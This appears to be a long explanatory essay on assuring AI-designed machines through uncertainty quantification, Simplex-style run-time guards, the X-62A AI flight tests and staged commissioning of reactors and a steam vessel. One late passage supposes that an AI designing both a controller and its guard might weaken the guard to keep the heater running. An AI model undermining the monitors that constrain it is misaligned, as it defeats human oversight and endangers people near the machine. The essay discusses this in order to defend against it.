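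The National Academies' *QMU and the RRW Program* notes that the designers of the first atomic bombs predicted their power to within a factor of two without any test data. By 1954, the US had carried out more than 40 nuclear tests, but the prediction for Castle Bravo was still wrong by a factor of two and a half. Those tests had taught the designers a great deal, but not about the reaction that caused this error.

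### What the National Academies criticised

The National Academies judged QMU to be sound and valuable, and recommended that the laboratories use it more. Their criticisms mostly concern the treatment of uncertainty, the U in QMU. The laboratories had put much of their effort into running a simulation many times with slightly different inputs and seeing how much the output changed. This measures how sensitive the simulation is to its inputs but not how far it is from reality, and it relies on an imperfect program to calculate the effect of each change correctly.

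The National Academies' *Use of the QMU Methodology* lists what this approach can miss. The programs left out some physical effects, possibly including some that nobody had recognised as important, and treated others only crudely. They also contained numerical errors that the laboratories did not estimate separately. Where experts did not understand the physics in detail, they tuned the programs' adjustable settings to match past tests, so a good match can hide two errors that cancel each other.

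Only comparison with experiment can show how wrong a model is, and only for the experiments that people have done. The National Academies saw no clear way to estimate a simulation's error for the next, different experiment without relying heavily on expert judgement. A senior manager at Sandia told them that quantifying uncertainty was still a goal, not a reality. Computers and methods have improved a great deal in the nearly 20 years since, but a faster computer doesn't correct for a physical effect that the model leaves out.

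Another criticism was that the laboratories had not agreed on what "±" means. Some people use it for one standard deviation and others for two. The following figures for the vessel assume that both errors are independent and follow the usual bell curve. If ±3 and ±1 bar are single standard deviations, the chance that the pressure exceeds the wall's strength is about one in 175. If they are two standard deviations, it is about one in five million, although the ratio is 2 in both cases. An approver who receives a ratio should therefore ask how many standard deviations each uncertainty represents. The approver should also be suspicious of the one in five million figure, because nobody has enough data to know the shape of the curve that far out.

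The National Academies also wanted the laboratories to separate two kinds of uncertainty, and illustrated the difference with an invented device. In the first case, loose manufacturing means that only 90% of the devices work. In the second, the devices are practically identical, and the experts are 90% sure that they all work. Both cases can appear in a report as "90%". Buying a second device raises the chance that at least one works to 99% in the first case, but doesn't help in the second.

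The same distinction affects how much we can learn from a test. We learn only a little about the next vessel by bursting a spare if the welds vary from vessel to vessel. But if the doubt is about how the steel behaves when hot, one good test at the right temperature could settle it for every vessel made from that steel.

QMU's answers for a complete nuclear weapon remain hard to check because the US stopped explosive tests nine years before the laboratories adopted the method. The National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012) concluded that the country could keep its weapons safe and reliable without such tests if it kept supporting the work. Critics object that almost nothing else enters service without a test of the finished product. The government certified the weapons again for 2025–2026, according to Navy Times' *Nominee to head US nuclear forces sees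 no need for warhead tests* (2026), but an official did not rule out a return to full-scale tests.

### Designs unlike anything already tested

Those annual assessments mostly concern designs that worked in past tests. A new design is harder to assess, and AI designers can produce very unfamiliar ones. In the 2000s, the US considered putting a replacement warhead into service without an explosive test. The National Academies thought QMU could in principle help certify such a design if it was close enough to tested designs and its ratios were greater than about 3. The Federation of American Scientists' *Reliable Replacement Warhead Is a Symptom, Not the Solution* reports that JASON, an advisory group of scientists, judged that the project was not yet ready for certification. Congress then refused to fund the project for 2008.

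There was no agreed measure of how close a new design had to be to tested ones. The National Academies preferred a design between two tested ones to one beyond them, and wanted any change to move away from known points of failure. By this standard, a vessel with a 2 mm wall is a modest step if vessels with 1.5 mm and 3 mm walls in the same steel have both passed. If an AI proposes a lattice of thin struts that no one has ever built, the tested vessels provide much less evidence about it, even if its simulated ratio is higher.

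A new design can also fail in new ways, and increasing one margin may reduce another. For example, a thicker wall makes the vessel stronger but slower to cool. The National Academies therefore asked for outside experts to review the whole design with their own simulations, early enough to change it. They also criticised the replacement warhead's test plan for assuming that nearly everything would go well and allowing too little for surprising results. An approver can look for the same weakness in a schedule that puts the burst test only a day before the first start, which leaves little time to respond to a surprising result.

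They suggested designing an experiment in which the system should misbehave, then checking whether it does. Before pumping any water into a spare vessel, the engineers could write down the pressure at which it should burst and where it should split. If it splits at a weld that was strong in the simulation, they have found an error in the model, even if the predicted pressure was exactly right.

When engineers lack knowledge, they can often add margin. The replacement warhead's designers got a larger ratio largely because the government relaxed the weight limit. The vessel's owner could pay for a wall 3 mm thick instead of 2 mm, which raises the calculated failure pressure to 30 bar. If the uncertainty grows in proportion, to ± 4.5 bar, the ratio is 18 ÷ 5.5, or about 3.3. Even if everyone had forgotten that hot steel is weaker, the true ratio would still be about 2.2. An AI told to save weight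 will tend to remove this spare metal, so the specification should state how much must stay.

If the heater never switches off, no practical wall is thick enough to hold the pressure. The water would pass 30 bar at about 234 °C and keep getting hotter, so something other than the steel has to limit the pressure.

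## Adding a simple guard that can stop the system

The heater needs a second way to switch off that works whatever the controller does. Engineers may never manage to check every line of an AI-written controller, but they can add a guard that is simple enough to check completely. For the vessel, this could be a pressure switch that cuts the heater's power.

In May 2016, a guard of this kind saved a student pilot flying an F-16 over Arizona. The pilot passed out while turning at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Software called the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System then rolled the wings level and pulled up, with less than 3,000 feet to spare. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) uses this rescue to introduce run-time assurance, in which a monitor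 overrides dangerous commands while a system is running. The method works the same way whether the commands come from a person or an AI.

### The Simplex arrangement

The best-known version of this guard in control engineering is Simplex, which Crenshaw (2008) traces to "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity", a 2001 paper by the computer scientist Lui Sha. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares Simplex to a driving instructor's car, which has two steering wheels and two sets of brakes. On the vessel, Simplex would repeat four steps every second.

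1. The AI-written controller reads its sensors and proposes to switch the heater on or off.
2. A backup controller, short enough for engineers to have checked all of it, makes its own proposal. It might simply heat below 8 bar and stay off above that.
3. A monitor reads the pressure from a separate sensor. It works out whether the backup could still keep the vessel below 12 bar if the heater ran at full power for one more second.
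4. If the backup could, a switch passes on the AI's command. Otherwise the switch gives the backup control of the heater.

Engineers have to trust the backup, the monitor and the switch, but not the AI's controller. So checking the system gets no harder as the controller grows more complex, and engineers don't have to repeat the checks each time the AI rewrites the controller's code.

The switching rule is the difficult part, because a system can still be within its limits when it is too late to keep it there. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour, which will hit the wall in about 14 thousandths of a second whatever its brakes do. Engineers call a state recoverable if the backup can keep the system safe from there on. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common switching rule, which moves the edge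 of the recoverable region inwards by the system's maximum rate of change multiplied by the time between checks.

The guard also needs its own hardware. If it runs on the controller's chip, a fault or malicious program there can disable both. *S3A* (2012) describes a version of Simplex that puts the backup and monitor on a separate processor. It cites Stuxnet, malware that reprogrammed industrial controllers, as a reason for the separation. The vessel's guard should also have its own heater switch, wired in series with the controller's, so that it can still cut the power if the controller's switch welds shut.

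Someone also has to decide what happens after the guard acts. If the guard returns control as soon as the pressure drops, a faulty controller could repeatedly push the pressure back up without anyone noticing. The guard can instead lock the vessel's heater off until a person has found out why the guard acted.

### How early the guard has to act

If the guard takes one second to read the pressure and open its switch, the controller's cut-off also applies to the guard. It must act by 10.7 bar, which leaves 0.5 bar for the pressure rise during that second and 0.8 bar for the rise from heat left in the metal.

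But the original specification allowed normal pressures up to 11.5 bar. A good controller could reach that safely by heating in short bursts near the top of the range, so that the metal never gets very hot. The guard's designers can't count on this, because the guard has to work when the controller leaves the heater on at full power. If the heater were left on like that at 11.5 bar, the pressure could reach 12.8 bar. So the guard has to act at 10.7 bar, and it would keep interrupting a controller that was working properly. Operators who lose their steam several times a day have a strong reason to bypass the guard.

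| Change | Guard must act by | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Run the vessel at a lower pressure | 10.7 bar | Steam at a lower pressure |
| Cut the guard's delay to 0.1 seconds | 11.15 bar | Faster hardware, and the guard still interrupts |
| Cut the delay and halve the heat stored in the element | 11.55 bar | A new heating element and new measurements |
| Raise the pressure limit to 13 bar | 11.7 bar | A thicker wall, or a smaller margin |

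A faster guard isn't enough by itself, because even one that acted instantly couldn't remove the heat already in the metal. Raising the limit to 13 bar would be reckless with the 2 mm wall, since the weakest plausible wall of that thickness fails at 13 bar when hot. The estimated failure pressure for the 3 mm wall under the same conditions is about 19.5 bar, which leaves a wide margin.

Running at a lower pressure is the cheapest choice and needs no new evidence about the steel. With the simple on-off rule, the pressure can overshoot the switch-off point by 1.3 bar, so the controller would have to switch the heater off at 9.4 bar to avoid triggering the guard. This option won't work if the owner's process needs 11 bar.

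Alternatively, a cleverer guard could measure the temperature of the heating element and wait longer when the metal is cool. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) describes the same trade-off between rules that engineers calculate in advance, which take little computing but can be too cautious, and rules that predict the system's behaviour as it runs, which take more computing. Every extra sensor and line of code is also something else to check, and the guard is only worth having because people can check all of it.

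### Shutdown systems in nuclear and process plants

Power stations and chemical plants usually have a cruder safeguard than Simplex. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes three levels of protection in nuclear power. The ordinary control system runs the plant efficiently. If the plant moves towards an unsafe state, a limitation system brings it back without stopping it. If that fails, a shutdown system, which engineers have checked far more rigorously than the other two, stops the plant. The limitation system exists largely because emergency shutdowns are disruptive and expensive.

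Chemical plants similarly keep a safety system with its own sensors, logic and valves alongside the control computer. A shutdown system is much easier to check than a Simplex backup because it only has to stop the system, not keep it running safely. Turning off the heater is enough to stop the vessel, so the approver can leave out the backup controller and lose only the steam supply.

A shutdown guard also has a testable reliability target. Suppose the controller drives the pressure up to the guard's setting once a year, and the guard fails to act one time in 1,000. If the two failures are unrelated, the pressure will pass its limit about once in 1,000 years. To support the one-in-1,000 failure rate, an engineer needs about 3,000 successful trips in a row. The engineer could complete them in a little over eight hours by feeding the guard a false pressure signal every ten seconds.

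Those trips test a new guard, but one that then sits idle and untested for years can break without anyone noticing and be useless when it is needed. If a guard breaks once in 20 years on average and somebody tests it every year, it will be broken about 2.5% of the time. Testing every two weeks reduces that to about 0.1%.

### AI agents in a fighter aircraft

The X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16 at the US Air Force Test Pilot School, is a striking example of using a guard around AI. Machine-learning agents flew it from December 2022 to September 2023 in a project by the school and DARPA, the US military's research agency. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports 21 test flights and more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software. The project ended with mock dogfights against an F-16 flown by a person. The two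 aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour.

An ordinary approval process could not have kept up with those changes. Edwards Air Force Base's *DoD artificial intelligence agents successfully pilot fighter jet* describes engineers switching between agents in minutes and flying updated agents within hours of the previous test. According to Defense News (2024), they sometimes loaded new software while the aircraft was in the air.

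The engineers did not change the aircraft's "safety trips". The Air Current explains that this system, which dates from the late 1990s, monitors more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches a limit, the system disconnects the experimental controls, steadies the aircraft and hands control to a safety pilot. The school's chief test pilot, Bill Gray, called the agents "completely unproven robots" but said every test had counted as low risk, meaning no riskier than normal flying in an F-16.

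The safety pilots could also disconnect the AI themselves, but according to Kohler they never had to during the dogfights. That is encouraging but weak evidence that the agents were reliable. The software kept changing, and even if it hadn't, 21 flights without a failure would support only a failure rate below about 13%. The case for flying rested mainly on the trips and the pilots.

It also depended on keeping away from the aircraft's real limits. Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control System*, analysed a proposed test in which a neural network would fly in formation with another aircraft. They note that the X-62A confines experiments to a smaller range of flight conditions than an F-16 can handle, which gives the safety pilot room to recover. The vessel's lower working pressure provides the same kind of margin.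 Their plan added a guard against collisions, backed up by the existing trips and finally by the pilot.

In September 2024, the school tested a gentler kind of guard on the X-62A. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe how it blends the pilot's command with that of an escape manoeuvre:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × escape command, where λ = e^(−βh).

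Here h is the room the aircraft would have left if it began the escape now, and β is a constant that sets how sharply the guard steps in. When there is plenty of room, λ is close to 0 and the pilot hardly notices the guard. At the edge, λ is 1 and the escape manoeuvre takes over completely. Human pilots tried to break the limits in 14 tests, and the guard passed all of them. In the altitude test, it kept the aircraft between 18,700 and 22,700 feet. In another test, the force on the pilot briefly exceeded the 4 g limit by a fraction of a g because the aircraft took a moment to respond. The vessel's guard needs its 0.5 bar allowance for the same reason.

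AI has since taken on harder tasks in the air. In February, The Aviationist (2026) reported on software for evading missiles. In April, agents using an infrared sensor intercepted airborne targets 27 times in eight flights (D'Urso, 2026, *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod*). That month, the school also tested an agent from an outside supplier and new rules to keep autonomous aircraft within limits that the user sets (Kohler, *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*).

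By July, AI was also flying a standard F-16 fitted with an add-on kit. DARPA (2026) says the kit leaves the aircraft's core software unchanged and lets the pilot use a switch to change between human and AI control. Stassis (2026) reports in *Air Force begins piloted flights, autonomy tests for modified F-16s* that a pilot still sits in the cockpit to monitor the agent, so a person is still part of the guard more than three years after the first flights.

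### Whether to guard the AI or assure it

Bloomfield and Rushby think that engineers should trust AI components as little as possible. Traditional safety engineering requires a nearly complete understanding of every critical part, which they consider infeasible for systems that learn from examples. They would rather surround the AI with simpler parts that people understand.

They support this with an argument about testing. If engineers know only that a system has run for n hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another n hours without failing is about even. But if they already have strong reasons to think it contains no dangerous faults, the same test supports confidence in about 10n hours. With such reasons, a new product that needs 100,000 safe hours in its first year, across all the copies in use, needs only 10,000 hours of testing, and the first year's experience can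 then support confidence in the second. A simple guard can qualify for this tenfold increase because engineers can inspect its design or prove it correct, but an AI component may not qualify.

The opposing view, which Bloomfield and Rushby call the trustworthiness perspective, is that engineers should make the AI itself good enough to rely on. Its best argument is that many dangers are hard to detect without AI. A pressure sensor is enough to protect the vessel, but a guard for a self-driving car has to recognise pedestrians. If the guard relies on the car's AI to detect them, it will miss anyone the AI misses. If it uses a simple radar and emergency brakes, it will act late and abruptly, and it won't cover every kind of accident. Tests by the American Automobile Association found that current automatic brakes helped somewhat with rear-end collisions but not at all with sideways collisions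 at junctions.

People who favour this approach propose to define what the AI must recognise, identify the dangerous mistakes, and train it on enough examples of each. Bloomfield and Rushby consider this good practice but don't think it gives enough assurance yet. They cite the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian pushing a bicycle in Arizona in 2018. Its sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept switching between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and something else, so it never correctly predicted her path. When they wrote, methods that guarantee steadier recognition worked only on fairly simple systems, and a steady classification can still be wrong.

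The backup can itself be an AI. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) check the backup's commands while the system runs instead of proving the backup safe in advance. They proved that this arrangement is safe, and in a case study it prevented collisions between simulated F-16s even though the neural networks sometimes gave unsafe commands. Users still have to trust the checks and the aircraft model they rely on.

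Bloomfield and Rushby accept that a car needs some of both approaches. They suggest a main AI, a separate AI that looks for danger, and a simple emergency system as backup, so that crude emergency stops are rare. The quality of the AI matters even with a good guard. If the vessel's controller drives the pressure up to the guard's setting 100 times a year instead of once, a guard that fails one time in 1,000 will let the pressure pass its limit about once in ten years. But the vessel is a much easier case than the car, because its main danger depends only on pressure, which a spring can measure. The approver should put most of the trust in the guard and treat every trip as evidence of a fault in the controller.

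### Where guards fail

A guard protects only against what it measures. The hazard list for the vessel includes a heater running with no water around it and someone opening the vessel under pressure. A switch that cuts the heater at 10.7 bar prevents neither. The first hazard needs a water-level switch, and the second needs a lock on the lid. Slow damage is easier to overlook. A controller that swung the pressure between 2 and 10 bar every few minutes could eventually crack a weld without setting off the guard.

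Some harms also happen too fast for a guard to stop. Once a weld has begun to tear, the vessel can burst in a fraction of a second, and cutting the heater's power won't help. The guard has to act on an earlier sign, such as rising pressure. If there is no earlier sign to measure, the protection has to be a stronger wall or keeping people out of the room.

Cutting the power works for the vessel because it is safe when cold. An aircraft can't stop in mid-air, so the X-62A's trips hand control to a pilot. A guard that brakes a car hard on a motorway may cause a crash. Nuclear reactors keep producing heat after they shut down. At Fukushima in 2011, the running reactors shut down automatically when the earthquake struck, but the tsunami then knocked out the power for cooling, and three of them melted down. For systems like these, the approver needs evidence that the system can reach a safe state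 and stay in it.

The last weakness, specific to AI designers, arises when the AI that wrote the controller also designs the guard. Both may reflect the same misunderstanding, causing a common-mode failure. An AI trying to keep the heater on could also weaken both. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Limiting AI/ML Tools To Ensure Physical AI Safety, Security*, a manager at Synopsys says that an AI monitor may improve security if nobody can tamper with it, but compares it to a firewall, which is a powerful tool for any attacker who gains control of it.

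The vessel's owner can avoid this by buying a standard mechanical pressure switch and a spring-loaded relief valve, which opens at a set pressure and lets the steam out. Neither contains software, and manufacturers were making both long before AI could design anything. The valve must be able to release steam as fast as the heater can produce it.

The guard may still depend on the AI through its settings. If the AI took the numbers behind the 10.7 bar setting from its own simulation, and the leftover heat actually adds 2 bar, even a perfect pressure switch will act too late. Someone other than the designer has to measure those numbers on the real heater, starting at a pressure low enough that a wrong guess does no harm.

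## Starting up in stages

Engineers can start the vessel at 2 bar and raise the pressure only when the results match what they expected. They call this commissioning, the planned sequence of tests that takes a new installation from assembly to full operation. It includes hold points, where testing stops until named people have accepted the results.

Commissioning is most developed in nuclear power. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses commercial reactors, published its recommendations in *Initial Test Programs for Water-Cooled Nuclear Power Plants* (2013). The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) covers all types of land-based nuclear power plant in *Commissioning for Nuclear Power Plants* (2014). Neither guide is law. The NRC accepts other methods from companies that can justify them, and its staff have since decided to revise its guide.

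### From an empty reactor to a full one

When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, which can split more atoms. A reactor is critical when each generation of neutrons is the same size as the one before, so that the reaction sustains itself. This is how a reactor normally runs. Control rods restrain the reaction by absorbing neutrons, and some reactors also use boron dissolved in the water.

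| Stage | What engineers measure | What they predict beforehand | What stops the sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests without fuel | Leaks, flow, vibration, valve and pump performance | The limits in the design documents | A result outside those limits |
| Fuel loading | Neutron counts as the fuel goes in | The counts at each step | Unexpected counts, a dead detector or lost contact with the control room |
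| First criticality | Neutron counts, rod positions, boron level | The rod positions and boron level at which the reactor becomes critical | Any unexplained change in the reaction |
| Low-power tests | The effect of rods and temperature on the reaction | The values in the core design | A significant mismatch with the safety analysis |
| Rise to full power | Heat, flow, vibration, radiation, response to disturbances | The plant's response at each power level | Results that the named reviewers have not accepted |

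The tests without fuel take longest. The NRC notes that past schedules typically allowed at least nine months for them and three months for everything afterwards, and it expects a justification for anything much shorter. Engineers run the plant cold and then hot, long enough for temperatures and pressures to settle, because new equipment often fails soon after it first runs.

Both guides require that the safety of the plant never depend on untested equipment, so the shutdown system has to pass its tests before the nuclear reaction is started. Engineers time how fast each control rod drops into the core, and if one is unusually fast or slow compared with the others, they test it again several times.

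A senior operator with no other duties supervises the fuel loading. If the neutron counts differ from the predictions, the IAEA wants loading to stop until somebody has found the reason and corrected any fault.

### Predicting the critical point

Operators can tell how close a reactor is to criticality before it gets there. Let k be the average number of neutrons in one generation for each neutron in the generation before. A small neutron source in the core supplies a steady trickle, and while k is below 1, each neutron from the source leads on average to a total of

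1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1 ÷ (1 − k).

Each source neutron leads to an average of 10 neutrons in total when the multiplication factor k is 0.9, and 100 when k is 0.99. The count rate rises so steeply near the critical point that the point is hard to judge from the count itself. Operators therefore plot the starting rate divided by the current rate, which is proportional to 1 − k and falls to zero at criticality.

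Suppose the detectors start at 100 counts a second, and operators withdraw the control rods in steps that each add the same amount to k.

| Steps withdrawn | Counts per second | Starting rate ÷ current rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 125 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 167 | 0.6 |
| 6 | 250 | 0.4 |

A straight line through these points reaches zero at step 10 and predicts 500 counts a second at step 8. If the detectors show 1,000 at step 8, the ratio is 0.1 instead of 0.2. A line through the last two points then reaches zero before step 9, so two more steps would take the reactor past criticality. The IAEA recommends shutting down immediately after an unanticipated change like this, and not continuing until the operators understand it.

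The speed of the rise matters too. Engineers describe it by the period, the time in which the power multiplies by about 2.7. The NRC recommends a period of at least about 30 seconds, at which the power grows roughly sevenfold in a minute. At a period of three seconds, the power would multiply by almost 500 million in a minute.

### Raising the power

Engineers normally take the first measurements after criticality below 5% of full power. They measure how strongly each group of control rods affects the reaction, and use the results to confirm that the reactor could still shut down with its most powerful rod stuck outside the core. A map of the neutrons across the core can reveal fuel loaded in the wrong place.

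For the most common type of reactor, the NRC wants hold points at about 25%, 50% and 75% of full power. The IAEA gives typical steps of 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 and 100%. At each level, the team checks the instruments against the heat the reactor produces, looks for leaks and unexpected radioactivity, and compares the plant's behaviour with the predictions. It also calculates how hot the fuel would get if the power overshot the next level and reached the automatic shutdown point.

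That automatic shutdown point rises as the tests progress. The NRC recommends a setting normally no higher than 1% of full power during fuel loading in reactors with working control rods, and about 5 to 20% for first criticality. After that, the setting should be no more than 20% beyond the next power level. An error in the early stages therefore triggers a shutdown at a small fraction of full power.

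Engineers also disturb the plant on purpose. They cut it off from outside electricity at 10 to 20% power, and at full power they suddenly disconnect the generator from its load. For these tests, the NRC wants predictions based on realistic values, not the pessimistic ones in the accident analysis. A plant could easily do better than a pessimistic prediction, and so pass, while behaving quite differently from the engineers' model of it. When the prediction is realistic, a result that misses it in either direction can reveal such a difference.

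The slow rise in power also makes repairs easier, because a reactor that has produced little power contains few radioactive products. But the NRC doesn't want the rise to take too long, because a long delay may be a sign of poor management or a basic design problem.

New kinds of safety feature need extra tests. The NRC will approve an unusual design without a full prototype if analysis, tests and experience give enough evidence for each safety feature and for how the features affect one another. An applicant can instead test a prototype across normal operation, disturbances and specified accident sequences. The NRC may then require a particular site, additional safety equipment or limits on operation until the tests are finished. Later copies of the plant may not need some of these tests.

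### Five new reactors in one summer

In the summer of 2026, several first-of-a-kind reactors in the United States went critical within weeks of each other. People had to approve these unfamiliar machines quickly to meet a deadline, and whoever approves an AI design may well have to do the same. Neither the developers nor the government presents the reactors as AI designs.

World Nuclear News' *US test reactors achieve milestones* (2026) describes the Reactor Pilot Program, which followed an order that President Donald Trump signed in May 2025. The program aimed for at least three test reactors to reach criticality by 4 July 2026, the country's 250th anniversary. The Department of Energy selected 11 projects in August 2025. Antares Nuclear's Mark-0 was the first to reach criticality, in early June 2026, followed by Valar Atomics' Ward 250 on 18 June and Deployable Energy's Unity on 1 July.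 *Aalo Atomics' Test Reactor Reaches Criticality at INL* (Patel, 2026) reports that Aalo's reactor reached criticality at Idaho National Laboratory in the early hours of 4 July. By early August, Oklo had announced that its Groves reactor in Texas was the fifth to do so.

Criticality is an early stage of commissioning. The Department of Energy (2026) calls Valar's test a "zero-power fueled criticality demonstration", meaning that the reaction sustained itself while producing almost no heat. Such a test provides good evidence about how the neutrons behave, since the engineers had to predict when the core would become critical, but very little about whether the cooling works at full power. Washington Examiner's *Nuclear developers race for Trump goal of 'criticality' before July 4 deadline* reports that Antares expects its reactors to produce electricity by 2027, so most of the rise in power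 was still to come.

Officials and developers argue that the old system was too slow for anyone to learn from real machines. Michigan Public (2025) describes a June 2025 meeting where officials told company leaders that the government should stop being a barrier. Oklo went from selection to criticality in less than a year, and says that building and starting Groves gave its staff practical experience that will reduce risks at its later plants. The Department of Energy's process also resembles the NRC's in many ways, and includes safety analyses for construction and operation.

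Critics object to the loss of independent oversight. The NRC was created in 1975 partly to separate the people who regulate nuclear power from those who promote it. TechSpot reports that the Department of Energy's own nuclear office runs the pilot programme, with only limited NRC involvement. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, called the programme an attempt to get around the laws on commercial nuclear power, and warned that even small test reactors can leak radiation in an accident. NPR's *Red, white and glowing blue* (2026) says the government radically cut back the rules for these reactors.

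The argument for speed is strongest at zero power, where a small reactor makes little heat and few radioactive products. Running a real core also reveals things that another year of calculation might not. Speed becomes harder to defend as the power rises, because an accident could release much more radioactive material. The five successful start-ups don't settle the dispute. Even if the reactors had been identical, five successes would support only the conclusion that the failure rate is below about 45%. These were five different designs, and they had barely warmed up.

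Hold points work only if the people who review the results can refuse to continue, and refusing is harder when a president has publicly announced the deadline. The Hubble project was late and over budget, and its staff found reasons to dismiss two correct measurements. Nobody has shown that anything similar happened in the pilot programme, but outsiders would find it hard to tell without seeing the test results and the reviewers' objections.

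### An AI adjusts an old reactor

AI was more directly involved in another nuclear experiment that summer. PUR-1 is a low-power research reactor at Purdue University in Indiana, built in 1962. Idaho National Laboratory's *Researchers achieve remote, autonomous power control of a research reactor* (2026), released on 13 July, describes how a team in Idaho adjusted the reactor's power without anyone moving a control rod by hand.

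The researchers began with an ordinary automatic control loop that measured the power and corrected it remotely. They then added a reinforcement learning model, a program that learns by trial and reward, running in software that simulates the reactor's physics. The system sent instructions to an auxiliary control rod to smooth out small fluctuations and hold the power steady. PUR-1's own safety systems could overrule it throughout.

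The laboratory gives no figures for how long the model ran, how much it changed the power or how it handled faults, so the trial shows that the arrangement can work but not much about its reliability. The AI also only operated the reactor and did not design it. Still, it was sensible to try the AI on an established reactor first. PUR-1 had run for decades, so if the power had behaved strangely, engineers would have suspected the new software first. If the reactor had also been new, they would have had to investigate both. Purdue University describes PUR-1 as the first US reactor to serve as a test bed for such tools, which the industry wants for advanced reactors that staff could run remotely.

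### Starting the pressure vessel

The steam vessel needs a much shorter programme. Before any heating, engineers carry out the cold-water test of the wall and the false-signal test of the guard. They also fit an accurate gauge that neither the controller nor the guard uses.

The next job is to predict how far the pressure will overshoot at each step. Near 12 bar, the 0.5 bar rise during a one-second cycle corresponds to about 2 °C of heating, and the 0.8 bar rise from leftover heat corresponds to about 3 °C. The controller may detect the pressure just as it passes the cut-off or almost a second later, so the water should end up 3 to 5 °C hotter than it was at the cut-off. Steam tables give the corresponding pressure.

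| Controller cuts the heater at | Predicted peak | Guard set at |
|---|---|---|
| 2 bar | 2.2–2.3 bar | 2.5 bar |
| 4 bar | 4.3–4.6 bar | 5 bar |
| 7 bar | 7.5–7.9 bar | 8.5 bar |
| 9.4 bar | 10.1–10.5 bar | 10.7 bar |

The same few degrees produce a much larger overshoot at high pressure. An engineer who saw an overshoot of 0.3 bar at the first step and expected the same at the last would underestimate it by a factor of about three. Engineers need a model to predict the results of a harsher test from those of a gentler one, and each new step tests that model again.

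Under the stopping rule, if a peak falls outside its band, the heater stays off until somebody has explained why. The rule covers low peaks too, because a peak of 2.1 bar at the first step, though harmless in itself, might mean that the gauge reads low or that the vessel holds more water than expected, and either could matter later.

Suppose the AI underestimated the leftover heat, which actually adds 2 bar near the top of the range instead of 0.8. At the first step, the pressure would peak at about 2.5 to 2.7 bar. That is clearly outside the band and would trip the guard, but the vessel could easily hold it. If the engineers had gone straight to full pressure and the controller had left the heater on, the guard would have acted at 10.7 bar, but the pressure would still have reached 13.2 bar, enough to burst the weakest plausible wall.

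At each step, the engineers should wait until the metal's temperature is steady, then simulate a fault. For example, they could freeze the sensor's signal and check whether the controller detects that it no longer matches the thermometer. Someone other than the designer compares the results with the written predictions, and the approver signs before anyone raises the cut-off. If the AI rewrites the controller after the 7 bar step, the engineers should go back to 2 bar unless they can show that the change doesn't affect the earlier tests.

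### Staging the release of AI-designed machines

After a machine starts up successfully, the next decision is how quickly to build more like it. There seem to be very few, if any, published proposals for releasing machines or infrastructure in stages specifically because an AI designed them. Staged release is more familiar for AI models. OpenAI released increasingly large versions of its language model GPT-2 between February and November 2019, and watched for misuse between releases.

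The NRC's treatment of new reactor designs is probably a closer precedent. The NRC's extra requirements depend on how far a design departs from familiar ones, regardless of who designed it. That seems a better test than whether an AI was involved, since AI will soon be involved in most designs. A small change that an AI makes to a well-known boiler needs less caution than a completely new boiler designed by a person.

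The operating record so far can help an owner decide how many vessels to add next. If ten vessels run for a year without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the yearly failure rate is 26%. At that rate, an owner who then ran 100 vessels for a year could lose about 26 of them, while one who ran 20 could lose about five. Burst tests and proofs can justify adding vessels faster, because they give reasons to expect few failures. But copies share design flaws, so a single cold week could cause all 100 to fail.

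Staging also requires someone to control how many copies are built. A boiler company can sell ten vessels and wait to see how they perform before selling more, but nobody can limit the number built once the plans are online, as in Wentworth's story of the fusion generator.

### Flaws that a staged start-up can miss

Some flaws appear only at the top of the operating range. A weld that holds at 7 bar may tear at 10, and the first three steps may give no warning. In 2002, the owner of the Quad Cities nuclear plant in Illinois raised the output of one reactor by about 18%, after it had run for nearly 30 years. Within months, the faster steam made the steam dryer, which removes water droplets from the steam, vibrate until a plate broke. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) now recommends watching for such vibration at every step up in power and having instructions to reduce power if the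 parts might reach their limits. Smaller steps near the top help, but the last one always takes the system to a level at which it hasn't yet run.

Staging also assumes that gentler conditions are safer, which isn't true of every machine. The Chernobyl reactor was least stable at low power. In April 1986, its operators were preparing a test that called for at least 700 megawatts of heat when the power fell far below that. They went ahead at about 200 megawatts, with some protections switched off, and the reactor exploded. For the steam vessel, low pressure is safer, but a low water level isn't, because it can leave the heater dry. An approver should ask the engineers to explain why each stage is safer than the next.

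A start-up lasting a few weeks also can't reveal problems that come with age, such as a weld that will crack after 15 years or limescale that builds up on the heater. The NRC accordingly describes some of its full-power tests as showing adequate margins at the "beginning of life". Engineers can still compare each year's measurements with the start-up results to notice slow changes.

Rare conditions are difficult to test during commissioning because the tests have to be safe. Both guides advise against any test outside the range that the safety analysis covers, and the IAEA also rules out tests that might damage the plant. These limits are reasonable, but they mean that the worst accidents, such as a core melt, can be studied only through analysis and experiments elsewhere. If the safety analysis doesn't cover a hard frost, the test programme probably won't either, unless one occurs during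 start-up.

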